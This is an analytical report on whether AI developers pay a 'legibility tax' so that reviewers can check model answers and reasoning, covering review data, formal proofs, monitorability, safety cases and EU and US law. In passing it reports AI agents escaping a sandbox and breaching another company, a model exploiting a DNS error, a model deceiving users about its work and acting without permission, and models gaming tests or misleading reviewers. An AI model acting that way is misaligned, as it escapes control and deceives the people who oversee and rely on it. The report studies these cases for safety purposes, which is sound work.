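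The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still do, such as reviewing and launching. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model shows what this implies. If code $X$ and human effort $H$ both start at 1 and count equally, output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

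Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. But if the code doubles and easier checking also makes human effort go 25% further, output rises by 46%. A developer selling to such a customer would do better to save the customer's reviewers time than to sell still more code.

Releases may have risen only slightly for reasons other than slow review. They come some time after the code is written, so part of the effect may not have appeared yet, and AI tools may write wordier code. Demirer and colleagues also found that more new apps were appearing in four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps had not grown. Code that is easier to check would not help a company if people don't want its apps. The data also leave out most software that companies write for internal use, where review may work differently.

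Evidence from open-source software gives less support to the commercial case. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five AI agents studied were merged faster on average than people's, although those from four of the agents drew more comments. One suggested reason for the speed is that agents get narrower tasks. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that when people wrote pull requests with AI, project members closed most of them without any explicit review.

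*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI may account for it. A 72% review rate would be easily high enough for model B to win with a 3-point accuracy loss, but too low with a 20-point loss.

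### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematicians often need checkable output more than programmers do, because a result that nobody can verify is of little use to them. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* says that a mathematician might spend hours studying an unknown correspondent's ordinary prose proof line by line, while a proof assistant such as Lean could check the logic of a formal version. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that it is hard to establish that research-level proofs are correct without expert review.

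In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of AI-generated proofs at once. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts covered 372 families of results. On average, each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If an expert needed 20 hours to check each manuscript, checking them all would take one person about seven years of full-time work.

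Lean could do some of this work, but only about 42% of the main results came with a formal proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the papers to be correct or fixable but worried about the proofs that Lean had not checked. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others.

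Some of the papers were very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him.

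A formal proof would settle whether the argument is valid, but it wouldn't make the paper readable. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes that people must still assess the assumptions and significance of a formally verified result, and that mathematicians doubt whether the AI-written solutions are clear enough to build on. The blog post *Slopocalypse* questions whether readers can trust the Lean checks. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, as with OpenAI's ten results from August.

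The release shows that some users want both formal proofs and clear writing. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, an independent advisory group of mathematicians had asked for formal proofs wherever possible, and for results that mathematicians can understand and verify before others rely on them. OpenAI said it had consulted the group, and in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* it promised to improve the exposition of future papers. It had already used human editing to make one of its most prominent write-ups, on the Riemann zeta function, more readable.

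But OpenAI can meet these demands without giving up any accuracy. For its earlier Navier–Stokes result, its system spent about 88 hours finding a proof and another 17 writing and checking a formal version, which added 19% to the time. Human editing also happens after the model has solved the problem. Since both methods translate a finished proof, demand for readable and checkable mathematics doesn't necessarily give OpenAI a reason to train its models differently.

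The mathematicians weren't paying customers either, since OpenAI gave the proofs away. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes advanced mathematics as marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic. Unreadable papers could make that marketing less effective, which would give the companies a commercial reason to write clearer ones, though a weaker reason than lost sales would.

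### If software does the reviewing

A customer may not care whether people can follow a model's work if tests or AI reviewers can check it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI review overtook human review within months of the new goal. By the end of the study, the company was approving some changes automatically. If such tools become reliable enough, the market for work that people can easily check could shrink to a few specialised uses, including those where the law requires human review.

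Automated checks have well-known weaknesses. A model can write code that passes a test without solving the problem, as in the monitoring experiments described earlier. AI reviewers can also miss mistakes that look plausible, as Li and colleagues found with their jury of models. Researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated code reviewers, according to He and colleagues.

Seeing only the finished work can mislead even a careful reviewer. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* describes an assessment that found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers. It presents the result as a warning about relying on checks of the final manuscript. If a paper reports an experiment that never took place, making the text easier to follow won't reveal the problem. The customer would need the data and a record of how the model did the work.

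AI reviewers might also create a new use for checkability training. If it lets a small model check the work reliably, the customer doesn't have to pay for a large one. This would save money even if no person ever read the work, but probably much less than replacing human reviewers would, so it would not justify losing many points of accuracy.

### What buyers can see

A customer can easily count how many answers its reviewers accept, but it can count the errors they accept only after those errors cause trouble, and only if it traces the trouble back to them. The acceptance rate can therefore make the less valuable model look better. The table adds a persuasive model, C, to models A and B. C is as accurate as A, but reviewers accept 90% of its correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones.

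| Model | Accepted answers | Accepted and correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 80% accurate | 72.0% | 64.0% | 8.0% |
| B, 60% accurate | 58.0% | 54.0% | 4.0% |
| B, 77% accurate | 71.6% | 69.3% | 2.3% |
| C, 80% accurate and persuasive | 86.0% | 72.0% | 14.0% |

A customer who looked only at the first column would choose C. But C is worth less than A if the harm from an accepted error is more than 1.33 times the benefit of a correct answer. The 77% version of B has a slightly lower acceptance rate than A, but it provides more correct work and lets through less than a third as many errors.

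The same problem can affect training. Coding tools already record how often developers accept their suggestions, and a company that used those records as a reward would push its model towards C. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found this pattern in 2024, and DeepSeek had a related problem with its helpfulness reward for R1. Neither result measures how persuasive current commercial models' wrong answers are, but both are reasons not to assume that a popular model's work is easy to check.

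Large customers could measure checkability themselves by giving reviewers 50 wrong and 50 right answers from each model, mixed together, and counting how many wrong answers the reviewers accept. At the rates in the example, reviewers would accept about 20 of A's wrong answers and 5 of B's, a difference too large to put down to chance. At 20 minutes each, the 200 reviews would take about 67 hours. A company that spends millions on AI could afford that, but a small firm would have to rely on someone else's results.

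### What companies have paid for

The company that He and colleagues studied was willing to pay much more for AI as its developers used it more. Its monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose from \$42 to \$856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Developers averaged about 44 pull requests each in April, so the company spent roughly \$19 on Claude Code per pull request.

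Reviewers' time is expensive by comparison. If an engineer costs \$100 an hour, \$19 buys less than 12 minutes of review, so a model that saved 12 minutes per pull request would be worth twice the price if it were just as accurate. A translator that added 30% to the bill, as in the earlier example, would cost about \$6 per pull request and would only have to save four minutes. Spending more on computing to make work easier to check could therefore make sense for a customer like this, even if the same customer would refuse a less accurate model.

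However, this company wanted more merged pull requests, and as far as the study shows, ease of checking was not why it chose Claude Code. It responded to the shortage of reviewers partly by automating review. Its spending is good evidence of demand for AI-written code and some evidence of demand for automated checking, but very weak evidence of what it would pay for a model whose code people could review faster.

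DeepSeek's work on R1 is slightly more direct evidence about demand for readability, because the company evidently expected users to like readable reasoning. But users may like it without getting better at finding mistakes in it, and DeepSeek's expectation doesn't show that customers would pay for it.

A developer could test demand by selling two versions of the same model, with only the more expensive one adding a justification for reviewers to its answers. The developer would need to tell customers how much review time the justifications saved and how many more errors they helped reviewers catch. Otherwise, customers might pay more just because the answers looked thorough. If customers who knew these figures kept paying for the more expensive version, the developer would have a commercial reason to make its model's work checkable, whether or not its rivals did.

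## Could safety requirements and agreements among developers make them pay?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI gave up weeks of training time and a planned release for safety. This mostly led to better containment and closer monitoring, and none of it clearly went toward making the models' work easier to read. OpenAI has since proposed shared standards that would make further progress depend on monitorability. No developer, alone or with others, is known to have committed to training models to give checkable answers.

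### Publishing monitorability scores

In July 2025 Korbak and 40 co-authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta who wrote in a personal capacity, asked frontier developers to measure monitorability. They also asked them to publish the results, the methods and their limitations in system cards, and to consider the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model.

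They suggest that if monitorability falls during training, a developer might release an earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved before the decline. Suppose a model answers 82% of questions correctly after 8,000 training steps, and a monitor reading its reasoning catches 60% of its attempts to cheat. After 6,000 steps, the model answered 79% correctly and the monitor caught 85%. Releasing the earlier version would mean giving up three percentage points of accuracy. Outsiders could tell that the developer had made this choice only if it published scores for both versions, and a system card may cover only the released one.

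Korbak and colleagues set no minimum score, because it was unclear how much monitorability each use requires. They also said a developer could accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in alignment. They warned that a firm commitment to preserve chains of thought in their current form could rule out better safety methods, such as training that corrects the reasoning itself. Their request therefore changes a developer's incentives only through publicity. A developer whose scores fall has to explain why but can still release the model.

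OpenAI's reporting is the best documented. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first model for which OpenAI published a controllability score. The model followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 0.3% of chains 10,000 characters long. GPT-6 Astra's score of 60.9% isn't comparable, because it covers much shorter chains. Astra's system card also reported direct tests of monitorability, and OpenAI has released its monitorability tests for others to use.

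It is unclear whether Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI publish comparable scores with each release. Anthropic has disclosed that it accidentally graded chains of thought during training, but those disclosures don't measure how well a monitor can read the resulting reasoning. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, because Emmons and colleagues designed their measures of legibility and coverage so that anyone could run them by giving a published prompt to a capable language model.

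Astra is the best test so far of what publication can do. OpenAI reported a substantial decline in monitorability and released the model anyway. The system card gave critics figures they could not have produced themselves, but it is unknown whether having to publish them changed the model.

### Making legibility a condition of training

A safety case could put more pressure on a developer than a published score, because the developer may have to stop a training run if its safety argument fails. In September 2026 OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

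IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes how OpenAI thinks companies should enforce them. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The safety case would also count in the performance reviews of the managers responsible for the run. This would change the incentives of the people who make training decisions, who might otherwise gain only from finishing sooner. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release.

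Suppose a developer's safety case for continuing a run depends on three claims: the model can't do serious harm without planning it in its chain of thought, a monitor will notice the plan, and staff can then stop the run in time. If the model learns to plan without writing anything down, the safety case fails. The developer then has to stop the run until it restores readable reasoning or finds a different argument. Giving up a few points of accuracy to restore readable reasoning would be a small loss if it let the run restart.

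*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes some of what such an argument would need. Developers would have to test which dangerous things a model can do without a chain of thought. They might also have to change training to keep the reasoning monitorable, or train another model to translate the reasoning into text that a monitor can follow. This translator would have a harder task than Kim and Lee's, which rewrote finished solutions, because it would have to preserve evidence of what the first model was planning.

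A safety case doesn't have to rely on readable reasoning, though. If a model performs $N$ tasks, commits a serious violation in a share $q$ of them, and the monitor catches a share $d$ of the violations, the expected number missed is

$$M = N\,q\,(1-d)$$

Suppose the safety case allows no more than one missed violation in 10 million tasks. With invented figures, a developer could meet that limit in different ways:

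| Model | Violations per million tasks | Share caught | Missed in 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 | 95% | 0.5 |
| New model that writes less reasoning | 1 | 80% | 2 |
| New model, made to reason at greater length | 1 | 95% | 0.5 |
| New model, trained to behave better | 0.25 | 80% | 0.5 |

The last row resembles OpenAI's argument for releasing Astra. A developer would pay for longer reasoning only if that were easier than improving the model's behaviour. The developer may also misjudge the new model's behaviour, because the monitor would flag it 16% less often than the older model even if both misbehaved equally often.

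OpenAI's safeguards overlap so that a failure in one need not cause harm. This is sensible, but it weakens the pressure to preserve any single safeguard, including readable reasoning. OpenAI decides for itself whether its arguments are good enough. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

A safety case could also depend on final answers being checkable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. If a model writes the software meant to contain its successor, reviewers need to be able to find flaws in that software. The company would then have a safety reason to train the model to write code that people or weaker models can check, though no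 known OpenAI guideline requires this.

### What OpenAI paid for after the 2026 incidents

OpenAI made its largest known sacrifices for safety after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and it held its largest planned run for longer. According to Help Net Security, the company used the time to secure its research environments, test them against attack and expand monitoring. It also stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access until it had built a safer way for them to do so.

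On 20 September a model in training exploited an error in the set-up of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. This pause and the one in August total 25 days, about half the median time a model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. Some work continued during both pauses, so OpenAI probably lost less than 25 days of progress.

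OpenAI estimated that the wider monitoring adds an ongoing 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors, though the cost varies by workload. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that a spokesperson told The Register that OpenAI would not pass this cost directly to customers. The 20% is twice the tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market, though it applies to only part of OpenAI's computing. OpenAI accepted it only after its own agents had attacked another company, so a developer that sees no comparable danger in hard-to-check answers may be less willing to pay.

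Most of this money and time went to containment. Monitoring is closer to legibility, because some of the monitors read what the model writes. Business Today describes several layers of monitoring. Probes first look for warning signs in the model's internal activity, which works even when the model writes very little. Other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript before deciding whether to involve a person.

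When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with these monitors in place, they raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain them), and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. In the September incident, the system flagged the problem within 15 minutes. These results make the monitoring look worthwhile, but it's unclear from them how much the readable reasoning contributed and how much came from the probes and the record of actions. OpenAI has a reason to keep reasoning readable while its monitors use it, but that reason will weaken if the probes improve enough.

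OpenAI came closest to giving something up for better final answers when it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI therefore held the model back partly because of what it told people, and false accounts of a model's work make that work harder for a reviewer to check.

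However, a model could honestly describe everything it did and still produce a proof that nobody can follow well enough to check. OpenAI may also have sacrificed little commercially. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because users would not have liked the model. OpenAI still hoped to use the same base model for later versions.

OpenAI stopped training when its containment failed and cancelled a release when a model behaved worse, but between the August and September pauses it released GPT-6 Astra even though it was harder to monitor.

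### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all co-written the 2025 position paper. They say they had been pushing inside the company for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitorability, and Korbak and Balesni say they believe OpenAI dismissed them over their safety work. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

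According to Understanding AI, the researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had invited to investigate the Hugging Face incident, though talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

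OpenAI responded on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, but gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private. The public evidence does not show which account is right.

The day before, the researchers had published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve the monitorability of frontier models, and let its researchers continue to talk openly with outside safety groups. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with those groups. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied being the source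 of The Information's report on Astra's design.

The letter's signatories went further on monitorability than the 2025 paper, which had let developers weigh a loss of monitorability against other benefits. They argued that OpenAI and other frontier companies should not pursue developments that reduce monitorability further while they rely on it for safety. Under a strict reading of the letter, a company that wanted a less monitorable model would first have to show that it no longer needed to read the model's reasoning. That would make the legibility tax hard to avoid, because higher benchmark scores would not justify the loss.

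A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. In its public statement, OpenAI also accepted that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry, including itself. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that the company would say it agreed whether or not it meant it. A delayed release or a less capable model would be better evidence of sincerity, because OpenAI would have to give something up.

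### What a joint commitment would need

If all developers paid the legibility tax, none would lose customers to rivals that avoided it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this argument for shared standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. They said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI had decided on it without knowing whether other developers held themselves to comparable standards. They gave no figure for the cost, and a company that wants its rivals to accept the same restrictions has reason to emphasise it.

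*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) describes a proposal for a series of capability thresholds. To pass each one, a developer would have to demonstrate that its safeguards were sufficient, and the criteria for the first would focus on monitorability. According to the article, the proposal builds on an essay by Jakub Pachocki, who called for developers to agree on the monitoring improvements needed before each threshold.

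Such a rule could make monitorability commercially valuable, because a developer that had preserved it could build a more capable model while one that had let it decline would have to wait. But Altman and Brockman also want standards that accommodate different technical approaches. A developer might then meet a monitorability requirement by showing that probes of its model's internal activity work well, without keeping the model's reasoning readable.

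The agreement would have to include enough developers that the rest couldn't quickly take the members' customers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi. That leaves out Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* lists Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, among those who want development to continue at full speed.

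Three members might be enough if the agreement delayed them only slightly. The best open-weight models trail the leaders by about four months, so they would still be two months behind if the agreement delayed its members by two months, but a month ahead if it delayed them by five. A closed developer outside the agreement that started closer to the leaders would overtake them after a shorter delay.

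Members would also need to see whether the others were complying. OpenAI wants to define capability thresholds partly by perplexity. This is hard to compare across companies because it is an average per token, and models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same passage the same total probability, with a logarithm of −2,000. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their perplexities are

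$$\exp\left(\frac{2000}{1000}\right) \approx 7.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exp\left(\frac{2000}{1250}\right) \approx 5.0$$

The second model looks better although both predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but developers would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, says Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay below a perplexity threshold and still make its model much more capable through reinforcement learning. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but the figures come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them.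 It has also left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

Monitorability is harder still for a rival to check, because developers hide their models' raw reasoning. An outside assessor with access to it could run an agreed set of tests. But if the tests were public, a developer could train its model to do well on them without making it easier to monitor elsewhere. To verify a promise to keep graders from seeing the reasoning, an assessor would have to inspect what the graders received during training. A developer's sincere assurance would not be enough, because OpenAI and Anthropic both exposed reasoning to graders by accident and did not notice at first.

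In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute announced that it would work with developers on technical best practice. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said the institute was not seeking to impose requirements, although the work could later inform formal standards. At the start of December no joint monitorability threshold was known to be in force.

Developers can also influence one another without an agreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "race to the top" in an essay quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and by his own account those companies almost always become more interested in it. thezvi adds that candidates may praise a practice because they want the job, which would mislead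 rivals about how much it matters. Still, a developer that published good evidence that its models' answers can be checked could attract staff and customers, and its rivals might copy it.

### A commitment for final answers

The Decoder reports that OpenAI has reaffirmed its commitment not to directly optimise the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models, even to make them more readable or consistent in style. A reward like DeepSeek's for reasoning in one language would break that commitment.

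The commitment doesn't apply to checkability training that rewards only the final answer, though a developer would have to watch for effects on the reasoning. No known commitment requires such training, either. A developer could therefore keep every promise it has made about monitorability while its models' proofs, code and explanations became harder to check.

Developers could check one another's compliance much more easily for final answers than for reasoning, because they can test rivals' answers. Each developer could promise that reviewers with a set amount of time would catch at least a certain share of its model's wrong answers and accept at least a certain share of its correct ones. An outside group would choose the test tasks and keep them secret. Developers could meet the standard by training the model, adding a translator or using some other method, and they would have a reason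 to find the cheapest one.

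## Could law, outside audits or liability make them pay?

No known EU or US law holds frontier developers to a standard like this for their models' answers. The closest requirement is in the EU's AI Act, but it covers only certain uses of AI and won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Product liability could give developers a financial reason to make mistakes easier to catch, though it excludes most business losses. A voluntary EU code deals with chains of thought more directly.

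| Rules | Final answers | Chains of thought |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Organisations using high-risk systems must be able to interpret the output | No explicit requirement |
| EU code of practice | No requirement that people can check them | Outside evaluators get access, and developers should report a relevant loss of legibility |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Indirect reward if fewer unnoticed mistakes injure people | Possible evidence in court |
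| California, New York and Illinois laws | No known requirement | No known requirement, unless a developer's own safety framework relies on them |
| White House accord | No known requirement | No known requirement |

### Output that an employer or a bank can interpret

*Article 13* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations that use a system, such as an employer that screens job applicants with AI. The system's instructions must state how accurate it is and, where applicable, what it can do to explain its output.

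Interpreting an output is easier than checking it. Suppose a hiring system gives an applicant 62 out of 100. An employer can interpret the score if the instructions explain what it measures and how often it is wrong. To check the score, the employer would need reasons to compare with the application, such as a qualification the applicant lacks. Article 13 doesn't clearly require those reasons, and it sets no minimum share of mistakes that a reviewer must be able to catch.

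Article 14, on human oversight, comes closer to requiring checkability. The people overseeing a high-risk system must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, be able to interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, and override it. An overseer who can't tell good output from bad will struggle to know when to override it, so checkable answers would help a company comply. The company could also comply in other ways, such as training its staff or adding a translator.

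Both articles apply to complete systems used for high-risk purposes. If a software company builds a hiring product on a frontier model, that company, not the frontier developer, must normally comply. The articles would put pressure on the frontier developer only if enough such customers preferred a model whose answers were easier to check. Most software development and mathematical research fall outside the high-risk categories.

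The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed these requirements from 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A system already on the market when the requirements start to apply does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly.

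The missing standards cause delay, but a standard for Article 14 could still require providers to show how many wrong outputs trained overseers catch. This would turn a general duty to allow oversight into something close to a requirement that outputs be checkable, but there is no known plan to include such a test.

### Reading a model's reasoning under the code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced ones. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet those extra duties. Developers can sign the code or show compliance another way. The European Commission could enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

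The code covers "systemic risks", which include large cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over a model. Several of its provisions concern the chain of thought:

- **Evaluation before release:** the teams testing a model get adequate access to it, including its chains of thought where appropriate. Qualified outside evaluators must normally take part.
- **Monitoring after release:** the developer gives outside evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to that version's chains of thought, if available. They also get access to a version with the fewest safety restrictions.
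- **Reporting:** the developer tells the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, about material changes that affect its safeguards. One example in the code is a chain of thought that has become "less legible by humans".

The developer doesn't have to arrange outside evaluation or this later access for a model that is as safe as one it has already assessed. Evaluators who get access may publish their findings, and the developer generally can't delay publication more than 30 business days. Such access would let outsiders examine reasoning that customers never see.

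If OpenAI follows the code, a drop in monitorability like GPT-6 Astra's would belong in its report to the AI Office. The code also requires the developer to explain why the model's risks are acceptable and what could invalidate that explanation. This resembles a voluntary safety case, except that a regulator sees the argument, though the public may see only a summary.

However, the code does not require readable reasoning. Samwald and colleagues list ways to make chains of thought more transparent as examples of possible safeguards, and a developer can choose others. A developer could sell a less legible model if it had good reasons to consider the risks acceptable.

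A duty to report a loss of legibility could also backfire. The easiest way to avoid reporting one might be to reward the model for reasoning that looks clear, which could teach it to hide misconduct. The code partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to describe the limitations of their safeguards. Its example is that training on bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to identify. A regulator could also ask whether any grader saw the reasoning during training.

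The code barely covers final answers that are wrong but convincing. It lists unreliable performance and a lack of explainability among the possible sources of systemic risk. But an error in a proof or an accounting program would rarely be a systemic risk by itself, so a developer could follow the code without making such errors easier to find.

### Paying for mistakes that nobody caught

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), manufacturers must compensate people harmed by defective products even if the manufacturer was not at fault. The directive treats AI systems as products and their developers as manufacturers. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025).

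A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A warning to check every answer would not make an otherwise defective system safe. Manufacturers must also allow for foreseeable misuse, including mistakes by inattentive users. The legal test is safety rather than legibility, so a checkable system has an advantage only if checking prevents harm.

Models A and B from the earlier example show how large that advantage could be. A was 80% accurate, and reviewers accepted 40% of its mistakes. The better version of B was 77% accurate, and reviewers accepted 10% of its mistakes. In a million reviewed tasks, people would act on 80,000 mistakes by A and 23,000 by B. Suppose that one in 100,000 of these mistakes injures someone, who then wins €200,000 from the developer. The expected cost is €160,000 for A and €46,000 for B, so B saves about 11 cents per task. A developer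 could afford to spend several cents per task on checkability. If only one mistake in a million led to such an award, the saving would be about 1 cent.

If nobody reviewed the answers, B would cost the developer more than A, because it makes 230,000 mistakes and A makes 200,000. Liability therefore gives developers a reason to make answers checkable where careful review is normal, as it may be in medicine. Where users usually accept the model's answers, a developer would do better to prioritize accuracy.

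The directive also doesn't cover many of the losses that checkability could prevent. Only individuals can claim, and only for harms such as injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and destruction of data not used professionally. A company that loses money because of a bug in its payment software can't claim under it, though it might have a claim under a contract or another law.

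It is also unclear how far the directive covers a model's answers. Under the directive, neither information nor the mere source code of software is a product. A developer might argue that bad medical advice is only information. The injured patient could reply that the AI system that produced the advice was unsafe software. No known court decision settles this.

### Does readable evidence help the developer in court?

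An injured person must still prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. This can be very difficult when only the manufacturer understands the technology, so the directive has rules to help:

- **Disclosure:** once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary, explains that disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and that courts can protect trade secrets. A court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.
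- **Presumption after a failure to disclose:** if the manufacturer doesn't hand over the evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that nobody yet knows whether courts will do this for minor lapses or only when key information is missing.
- **Presumption because of complexity:** if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both. The claimant must first show that what the court is to presume is likely.

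The manufacturer can rebut either presumption, and a clear record of how its system reached an answer might help. But the same record could help the claimant. Suppose a developer with unreadable records loses 60% of its cases, whether or not its product was at fault. With readable records, it loses 20% of the cases where the product was sound and 95% of those where it was defective. If $g$ is the share of claims that involve a real defect, readable records reduce its losses when

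$$0.20(1-g) + 0.95g < 0.60$$

This holds if $g$ is below about 53%, so the evidence rules favour legibility for a developer that expects to be in the right in most cases. A developer that expects to be in the wrong would do better with records that prove nothing, unless the court treats such records as a failure to disclose.

Neither rule requires a developer to train its models differently. Expert witnesses could explain the evidence after the event, as they do for other complicated products. Since disclosure covers evidence the manufacturer already has, some developers might respond by keeping fewer records of their models' reasoning.

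The directive could also make ignoring the AI Act more expensive. A court presumes a product was defective if it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 14 applies, an injured person might argue that a system was defective because nobody could oversee it properly.

### What American audits cover

California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as very similar in scope, apart from the audits that Illinois added. All three focus on catastrophic risk, and none is known to require that people be able to check a model's ordinary work.

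Under the Illinois law, developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations, including following its published framework. If the framework required reviewers to catch 90% of a model's mistakes in security software, the auditor could check whether they did, but the auditor would have no obvious reason to test checkability if the framework never mentioned it.

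A law that enforces developers' own promises may discourage them from making demanding ones. The penalties are small, though, at up to \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for later ones. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, \$3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue. If checkability training cost it more than that in lost sales, breaking a promise once could be cheaper than keeping it, ignoring damage to its reputation.

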